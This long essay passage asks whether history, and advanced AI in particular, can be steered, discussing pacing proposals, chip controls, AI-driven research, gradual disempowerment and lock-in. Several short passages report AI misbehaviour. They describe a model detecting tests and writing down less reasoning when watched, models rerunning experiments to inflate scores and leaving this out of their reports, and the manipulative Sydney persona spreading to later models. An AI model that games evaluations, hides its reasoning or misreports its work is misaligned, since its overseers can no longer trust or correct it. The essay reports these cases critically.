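A bigger gap in the Mechanize argument is its assumption that whoever builds a powerful AI will benefit from it. The builder may be unable to control it, and a country gains nothing from an army that won't obey it. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, wrote in November 2026 that they would rather never build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, than lose human control of the future by building it. Competition does not force anyone to adopt a technology that they expect to ruin them. But developers disagree about how dangerous advanced AI would be, and the one who worries least may build it first.

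### What inevitability would leave open

Even if full automation is inevitable, its date could still change. Barnett and colleagues must accept this if they want to hasten it, and if some people can hasten it, others may be able to delay it. Drago compares Barnett and colleagues to Karl Marx, who called revolution a law of history and then wrote a pamphlet to help start one. The comparison is a little unfair, because someone can be sure that a thing will happen and still want it sooner.

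The route to an inevitable outcome matters too. *Water Above the Ocean*, a reply by a self-described technological determinist, uses the end of the British Empire as an example. Britain was too small to rule distant countries for ever, so Canada, Australia and India would all have become independent eventually. Canada and Australia did so slowly and peacefully, but Indian independence came with a partition that displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands.

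The same technology can also have different effects in different societies. Chinese printers had movable type about four centuries before Gutenberg, but most kept carving whole pages into wooden blocks because Chinese has thousands of characters. In Europe, where alphabets are short, printing with movable type spread within decades. Knowing which technology is coming is therefore not enough to predict its effects. The example doesn't show that people can steer a technology, however, because the difference came from circumstances rather than anyone's choice.

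An economy fully automated by AI might belong to a few companies, one government or most of its citizens, or it might be under nobody's control. These outcomes would be very different for the people living through them, even if the machines could do the same work.

Some critics of the essay cite individuals such as Petrov, who is a poor example because he could not have launched anything. Still, a nuclear war in 1962 would surely have changed when advanced AI arrived and who built it, even if someone would eventually have built it.

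Another objection is that humanity may get better at acting together. Nothing like the Montreal Protocol was possible in 1800, when no international body could have organised it and nobody could have measured its results. A more coordinated civilisation might be able to refuse technologies that past societies could not. But coordination may improve too slowly, because international institutions have taken generations to develop and advanced AI may be only a few years away.

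Whether to hasten AI depends on its benefits and risks, not on whether it is inevitable. Barnett and colleagues stress medical cures, and people could die waiting for them. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, very generously, that advanced AI would prevent every death from the day it arrived, so that a year's delay would result in 60 million deaths. The delay would still prevent more deaths than it caused, on average, if it lowered the risk of a disaster that killed everyone, now 8.3 billion people, by more than about 0.7 percentage points.

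Someone who favours speed could reply that an extra year might not lower the risk by that much, or might raise it by letting a less careful developer catch up. That is a reasonable argument, but Barnett and colleagues do not make it in their essay, nor do they discuss the risk of such a disaster.

### Where effort makes a difference

Dafoe takes a position between the determinists and their critics. He told 80,000 Hours that people who want to shape history should work where their effort will have a lasting effect and avoid places where the surrounding system will cancel it out. If a company refuses to build a profitable product, for example, its customers can go to a rival and little changes. If the same company invents a cheap safety method and publishes it, rivals can copy it at little cost.

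One way to apply this advice is differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Jonas Sandbrink, Dafoe and colleagues set out the idea in *Differential Technology Development* (2022). It does not require stopping any technology permanently, because changing the order in which inventions arrive may be enough.

Protection can take several forms. The seat belt makes a dangerous technology safer, and Dafoe thinks people could in principle have invented it before the car. A vaccine protects people from a harmful virus, whoever made it. Solar power can replace coal altogether. Drago adds that defences against hacking can come before the attacks, just as people can build a bigger shield before anyone has bigger arrows.

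Dafoe considers the idea very important but hard to carry out. Someone has to find two workable paths for a technology, which is difficult because companies would already be racing to take the next workable step if it were easy to see. That person must then predict which path will turn out better, taking into account the effects of later inventions that nobody has thought of yet.

Companies might also have done the protective work anyway. Dafoe's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes answers like the highly rated ones more likely. Researchers worried about advanced AI helped develop this method, and it made chatbots much more useful. Dafoe guesses that without investment in safety, companies might still have developed such methods about two years later, because they needed them to make good products. His interviewer,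 Rob Wiblin, raised the worse possibility that the researchers had mainly sped up the technology they were worried about.

Dafoe still thinks safety research is a very good bet. He recommends looking for problems that companies would not otherwise solve in time, such as how to detect an AI that hides its real aims. This problem has since become more urgent. *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that Astra, one of OpenAI's models, could tell about half the time that it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when the testers told it that someone was reading. The testers said they could not tell whether Astra was safe, but OpenAI released it. Commercial pressure is evidently not enough to solve this problem before release.

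The Chinese company Moonshot tried to hold back one dangerous skill while improving everything else. Before training Kimi K3.1 Pro, it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) reports that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, doubling its failure rate. But the previous model had scored 33 per cent, so the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement. Moonshot then made the model available for anyone to download, and a skilled user could try to train the missing knowledge back in.

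### Slower by days or by months

Much of the effort to steer AI in 2026 went into slowing it down. In July, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, which *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reprints. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools a slowdown would require, because each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, also favour preparing now, with policies that would do little harm if the danger proved exaggerated.

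In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in September for the industry to improve its models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported him, but President Trump refused and China's leader Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

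Later that month, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord has no legal force. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

On 30 November, Anthropic said it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and make the model more reliably do what people intend. No particular incident prompted the delay. The company will also wait 14 days before using each new leading model for research on making AI more capable.

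The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, modeled the effect of Anthropic starting one training run six weeks late. The delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The effect is small because Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods while they wait.

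The 14-day wait matters more, because it affects every new model that could help to build the next one. If Anthropic kept to it throughout, it would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for a law that makes companies wait 60 to 90 days. Lifland's group estimates that this would postpone the automation of research by about two months and of office work by three and a half to five months. The group says these figures are very uncertain, and they come from a model of events that have never happened. But they suggest that a binding rule would delay automation much more than one late training run would.

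Outsiders also have no good way to check the delay. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see when training starts. In an October document, before its shares went on sale, the company had already told investors about a delay of more than a month. A false statement in that document could have legal consequences, so the blogger believes the delay is real. But the blogger also thinks Anthropic is presenting an old decision as new. Smallpox vaccinators and ozone scientists had independent measurements. Anthropic has begun to let outside evaluators work inside the company, which could eventually provide a similar check.

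Amodei hopes that one careful company can improve the others, which he calls a "race to the top". He asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to say so to the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is an attempt to create favourable incentives instead of relying on luck. But it works best for a company that is ahead, and staying ahead speeds up the whole field, as Amodei admits. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* objects that Anthropic draws other companies into both this race and the race to stay ahead, and that its own safety standards are still far too low.

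OpenAI's behaviour is good evidence for Barnett and colleagues' point about the force of competition. In September it paused training and testing of its most capable models for safety and security work. It later cited the cost of that pause as a reason for shared rules, and proposed that developers should prove their safeguards work before building more powerful systems. But since 2025 its own safety policy has allowed it to relax some requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them.

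### How much time can one country buy?

A company that slows down alone can lose its lead quickly. According to WPXI, Amodei said that the American companies are usually only a few months apart, and that Chinese models are seldom more than six months to a year behind them.

The gap is also small for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public, and the best American one about six months behind. If the leading companies paused for a year, open-weight developers would probably catch up with today's best models well before the year ended. They might find it harder to go further, since followers learn a lot from whoever is ahead.

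The United States has also tried to slow its competitors. Chinese companies had been renting computing power from data centres abroad to use Nvidia's chips without importing them. A US rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (November 2026).

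This could have a much larger effect than Anthropic's delay. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to such chips. That estimate comes from unnamed sources, and nobody yet knows how strictly officials will enforce the rule.

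A country can keep a valuable technology from others for a long time. China kept silk-making secret from the West for many centuries, until smugglers brought silkworm eggs to Constantinople in the sixth century AD. But the secrecy didn't stop China from making silk, and the chip rule doesn't stop American companies from building more powerful AI. The rule makes the course of AI safer only if those companies use a longer lead to be more careful.

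Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how much time it would take to make the risks of AI very small. Amodei thinks a pause is neither possible nor desirable, and that the right choices can make the risks that small. Lifland thinks this would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead, so the United States would need an agreement with China.

The AI Futures Project has published a plan for the two countries to pause the most advanced research for a couple of years and check that neither is cheating. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* says the plan reads a bit like a fairy tale. The two governments have taken one much smaller step, towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents to each other.

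## Would advanced AI make history easier or harder to steer?

Even a successful pause would only postpone the question of what people could still choose once advanced AI existed. If machines do most of the research, people may face more change in a decade than their grandparents saw in a lifetime, but they may also have much better tools for predicting the effects and agreeing on what to do. Whether history becomes easier or harder to steer depends on how fast AI improves and on whether governments and companies still have reasons to serve people whose work they no longer need.

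### Researchers that money can buy

AI could restart the idea feedback loop that falling birth rates ended. A company that earns more can pay for more computers and run more copies of an AI researcher. A baby takes more than 20 years to become a scientist, but a company can start another copy of a trained model within minutes.

Companies already buy research effort by paying for AI. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices, 62 per cent more than in September. One researcher in ten used at least $23,000 worth a day.

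This would not necessarily make growth accelerate. In Jones's equation, *λ* measures the effect of more researchers and *φ* the effect of existing ideas on the search for new ones. Suppose that machines do all the research, and that their number rises in proportion to *A*, the level of technology. The equation then becomes:

growth rate of *A* = constant × *A*^(*λ* + *φ* − 1)

Growth speeds up as technology improves if *λ* + *φ* is greater than 1, and slows down if it is less. Kremer's rough estimates add up to 1.6, so each doubling of technology would make growth about 50 per cent faster.

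Other estimates are much less favourable. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues, compared research effort with its results in several industries. If *λ* is 1, its figures imply a *φ* of about −2.1 for the American economy as a whole, so growth would slow even with machine researchers. For computer chips, *φ* is about 0.8, which easily meets the condition. AI might therefore accelerate progress in some fields but not in others.

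The condition is much easier to meet if robots can also build factories, power stations and computers. The number of machine researchers could then grow even if technology did not improve.

Several things could still hold growth back. AI researchers need computing power for their experiments, and a million of them sharing the same computers would spend much of their time waiting. Plant breeders have to wait for rice to grow, however clever they are. Any step that people still had to do would also delay the whole project.

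Nobody knows how tight these limits are. Ho and Whitfill, writing for the research group Epoch AI, ask how much faster AI would improve if a million AIs, each better than the best human researcher, worked on it. They think the data behind this debate are much less reliable than most people realise, and that experiments are the best way to get better data. For example, a company could give some of its teams much less computing power and measure how far they fell behind the others.

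### What machine researchers can do so far

METR measures an AI model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The best models had a horizon of about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months.

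Those tasks have answers that are easy to check, and AI is already very good at such problems. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, AI has helped settle a mathematical problem that had been open for 87 years. AI is weaker where success depends on judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

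Everyday research is also harder for AI than the tests. At OpenAI, AI agents completed only 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, though a model with a 27-hour horizon should find a three-hour task easy. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that figures like these make the popular forecasts look far too optimistic. But the success rate had doubled in seven months, from 23 per cent in March.

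*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether models could carry out a whole research project. Two models each got 3,000 hours on AI chips to invent a better way of training AI. Epoch AI compared their results with a recent human technique, unknown to both models, in which an AI learns from its own past mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol made a small gain, apparently by copying older methods. Adjusted for slower training, this gain was 15 per cent of the gain from the human technique. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

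Both models also reran nearly identical experiments until luck raised their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's report omitted them. Even two newer models that had probably seen the human technique in their training data could not fully match it.

AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports a similar failure on two unpublished research questions. AI agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results.

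The best evidence that the loop may already have started comes from inside Anthropic. METR's best guess, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is that the company now improves its models twice as fast as a year ago, but the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR ruled out extra computing power as the cause and attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI doing research. According to the report, though, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics also doubt whether METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it relies on.

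Even if METR is right that progress has doubled in speed, it will keep accelerating only if each better model helps developers build the next one sooner. A year of faster progress is too little evidence to show whether that will happen.

### A century in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research group Forethought argue that AI could produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. They estimate that AI's research capacity is growing more than 500 times as fast, because companies keep adding computers and finding ways to get more work out of each one. Once machines do as much research as people, total effort will grow at nearly the machines' pace.

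Jones's equation supports part of this, because it implies that progress ten times as fast would need research effort to grow by up to 50 per cent a year. AI's capacity is growing much faster than that, so MacAskill and Moorhouse could be wrong by a large factor and still reach the same conclusion. They also assume, less convincingly, that extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments, equipment and time.

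If advanced AI makes events move much faster, governments will have to make decisions much faster too. Thirteen years passed between the first warning about CFCs and the Montreal Protocol. At ten times the speed, governments would have had about 16 months to notice the danger, argue about it and sign a treaty, and the 13-day Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted little more than a day.

### The Choice Transition

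AI could also make people much better at steering. In *The Choice Transition*, Cotton-Barratt and Douglas describe how physics led to life, and biological evolution to human culture, without any foresight. People can look ahead, and they have planned railways, vaccination campaigns and the United Nations. But people in the 1870s would hardly have chosen to leave their descendants nuclear weapons and climate change.

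Cotton-Barratt and Douglas use the term "Choice Transition" for the point when deliberate steering becomes strong enough to decide which new forces gain power. Whoever did the steering could then stop anything from displacing them, so the change would probably be permanent. They would need enough power, the foresight to understand new forces, concern for the long term, and the ability to act together. The world is far from meeting these conditions today, but Cotton-Barratt and Douglas think somebody very probably will eventually.

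That could be a dictator, a well-informed democracy, or many factions that disagree about most things but can still avoid outcomes none of them wants.

AI could help people foresee the consequences of their plans. It could also make agreements easier to reach and verify. Two governments could each send an AI negotiator, let the two exchange secrets, and delete both once they had a deal. An AI inspector could search a laboratory and report only whether it found a banned weapon. The 1972 biological weapons treaty lacked inspections, and governments might accept them more readily if their other secrets were safe.

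All this requires AI that people can trust. The models in Epoch AI's test exaggerated their own results, and it would be disastrous if an AI used for weapons inspections did the same.

AI could also make history easier for a few people to steer while giving everyone else no say. Mao relied on frightened officials to tell him what was happening in the villages, but a ruler with capable AI could monitor every village directly. AI systems might also end up steering history themselves, with or without anyone's consent.

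Advanced AI might make history harder to steer by making competition fiercer. A company can now treat its workers better than it has to and still survive, partly because its rivals are inefficient too and employ people with consciences. Rivals run by AI might be neither inefficient nor restrained by their employees' consciences. If research also speeds up, one group might gain lasting control before most people understand what has changed.

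A reader's comment on *The Choice Transition* argues that lasting control is harder than it sounds, because the people in charge would have to control every kind of competition forever. That includes competition within their own decision-making, since learning involves trying things out and keeping what works. This is a strong objection to the idea that control could be permanent, but people could prevent many disasters with much less control.

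### When institutions no longer need people

Douglas also co-wrote the much gloomier *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which argues that people could lose control of their civilisation without any AI rebelling or even disobeying an instruction.

Kulveit and colleagues think institutions keep serving people's interests for two reasons. People vote, strike and choose what to buy, and institutions need people to function. The second reason is easy to overlook because no state or economy has ever been able to do without human workers. Garfinkel similarly argues that automation would weaken democracy, but Kulveit and colleagues extend the argument to markets and culture.

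About 60 per cent of American output goes to workers as pay, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 per cent of output. Companies therefore have good reason to make what ordinary people want. If AI did the work, most people would have less to spend, and companies would have less reason to serve them. A company that kept humans making its decisions would be slower than rivals that used AI. Employers also have to pay taxes and follow safety rules for human workers, while few such requirements apply to AI. Young people who expected machines to take a job might not train for it, which would give employers another reason to automate.

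People might still live well on welfare payments or income from shares while losing influence over what the economy produces. In the worst case, AI businesses would outbid them for land and energy, and people would struggle to afford necessities.

Governments need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and any of these can refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by taxes on AI companies to an oil-funded government, which can buy the loyalty of powerful groups without taxing its citizens. AI could also replace the police and soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd.

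Culture has also needed people. A belief that ruined everyone who held it usually disappeared with them, which limited the harm it could do. If AI systems can create and spread ideas among themselves, a harmful idea could survive without human believers.

Trying to fix one of these problems can make another worse. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. People would have money again, but they would depend on a government that no longer needed them. Companies could also use their profits to lobby against the tax.

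Critics can reasonably ask why people with loyal and very capable AI advisers would let themselves be disempowered. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that noticing the problem is not enough if any company or country that acts alone loses to its rivals. That is a good answer, but it makes disempowerment a coordination failure, which AI might help to prevent. It may therefore matter a great deal whether people learn to use AI to reach agreements before they lose their bargaining power.

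Most people could also lose control without humanity as a whole losing it. If human shareholders kept control of their companies' AI systems, a small group of people would still be in charge. Spreading ownership more widely would help with that problem. It would help much less if AI systems acted too fast, and in ways too complicated, for any owner to supervise, as Kulveit and colleagues expect.

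The comparison with oil is not conclusive either. The political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over many decades and found no general tendency for oil and minerals to make them less democratic. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Retired people also show that a group can do well without working, since they vote and governments pay them pensions. But they have working relatives, and most workers expect to retire one day. A whole population without useful work would be in a much weaker position.

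The argument gives good reasons to think that incentives would come to work against people, but much weaker reasons to think that voters, laws and owners could not counteract those incentives.

### Learning from machines

In *Machine culture* (2023), Levin Brinkmann, Maxime Derex, Joseph Henrich and others argue that AI is already changing cultural evolution. Recommendation systems affect which ideas people come across, chatbots teach them directly, and AI produces new ideas for them to copy.

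People can benefit from AI that outperforms them. Minkyu Shin and colleagues (2023) analysed more than 5.8 million moves made between 1950 and 2021 by professional players of the board game Go. After AI became better than any human player, the professionals made better decisions and tried new moves more often.

People do not always keep what they learn from machines. In a 2022 experiment by Brinkmann and colleagues, people solved planning problems in sequence, each after seeing the previous solution. In some of these chains, an algorithm took one person's place. The next person did better, but the improvement soon disappeared further down the chain. People seem to have drifted back to strategies that felt more natural to them.

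Ideas may also become too similar. Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024) found that writers who could get story ideas from AI wrote stories that readers considered more creative, but these stories were more alike than those written without AI. In Henrich's model of copying, a group improves faster when its learners differ more, so a world where everyone learns from the same few AI models might improve more slowly.

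AI agents can already develop their own research cultures. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* describes 936 agents that spent 12 weeks doing research, sharing their methods and criticising each other's work. People chose the broad themes and left everything else to the agents. The agents' papers scored higher than human ones for rigour and clarity, but only 20 per cent introduced a genuinely new method, concept or problem, compared with 89 per cent of human papers. The agents tended to settle on small variations of existing tests.

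An idea can also spread because machines can easily reproduce it. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes called itself Sydney and became hostile or manipulative, though it did little harm. Nobody chose to pass the character on, but users posted the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and some of this text ended up in the training data of later models. Kulveit and colleagues report that models from other companies could then adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting.

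### Could one generation settle the future?

Most political projects fade. Hitler's supporters spoke of a thousand-year Reich, but it lasted 12 years. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that advanced AI could make some choices last far longer, possibly as long as civilisation itself. If so, this century could matter much more than earlier ones.

Regimes have usually ended because rulers died, officials stopped obeying or rivals defeated them. A dictator with advanced AI might leave behind a system that carried out his wishes indefinitely, and might replace officials who could disobey him with machines. If he also controlled the whole world, he would have no foreign rivals.

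Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman explained how such a system might avoid drifting from its original aims. A government could train an AI to interpret its constitution, store identical copies in many places and compare them regularly to find errors. Instead of arguing about what its founders would have thought of a new technology, as people now do about the American founders and the internet, a future government could ask a preserved AI that had learned its founders' views in detail.

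Lock-in could also follow from many small decisions. MacAskill suggests that people may become able to design the values of their successors, whether children or AI systems. If each generation made sure that the next one shared its values, moral change would slow down or stop. Star systems might also be so easy to defend that whoever settled them first could keep them permanently.

Each of these mechanisms depends on technology that nobody has built, and a system that works for 50 years may fail in a situation its designers never imagined. But lock-in can be worth preventing even if it is uncertain or would not last for ever. If Europe's rulers had been able to lock in their values permanently in 1750, they would have locked in slavery too.

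### Should anyone steer?

Long before modern AI, C. S. Lewis argued in *The Abolition of Man* (1943) that what people call humanity's power over nature is really the power of some people over others. Each generation gains power over its descendants, but those descendants can usually rebel. If one generation could make its descendants whatever it liked, everyone born later would be "the patients of that power". These later generations might have wonderful machines, but their ancestors would already have decided how they would use them.

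Lewis also doubted that such planners could choose well. Once they treated all inherited morality as something to redesign, they would have only their own impulses to guide them, and they had not chosen those impulses. Their decisions would be as blind as the forces they had replaced. Lewis's argument goes too far, because people can criticise one moral belief on the basis of others, as the abolitionists did. But it is a good reason not to let any group redesign everyone's values at once. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas discuss Lewis's fear, but the democratic version of their transition would not need a ruling group with that much power.

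The economist Friedrich Hayek raised a different objection, that nobody knows enough to steer a whole society. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he gave the example of tin. If a source of tin disappears, the price of tin rises, and people all over the world use less without needing to know why. No planner could collect everything those people know about their own needs and alternatives.

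AI could collect far more of this knowledge than any human planner could. But people often discover what they want only by trying things, and an economy full of AI systems would be harder to predict. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas accept that foresight may never catch up with the world's growing complexity.

Undesigned order can also produce results that few people would choose. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas give the example of factory farming, which arose from ordinary people's taste for meat and from competition among farmers. The markets Hayek described also respond to whoever has money. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, that group might no longer include most people. Leaving the economy alone would then be much riskier than it was in Hayek's lifetime.

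Hayek accepted some kinds of deliberate action. In his 1974 Nobel lecture, he compared good policy to gardening, in which people create the right conditions for growth without trying to shape each plant. Such steering might prevent irreversible disasters and stop anyone from seizing permanent control, while leaving later generations free to change course. It is much easier to defend than a plan for the whole future, because it requires less knowledge and does less damage if the planners are wrong.

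But it still requires power. Someone has to be strong enough to stop a government or company from taking over, and others have to be able to remove them if they abuse that power. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas point out that even avoiding a Choice Transition would require much deliberate steering.
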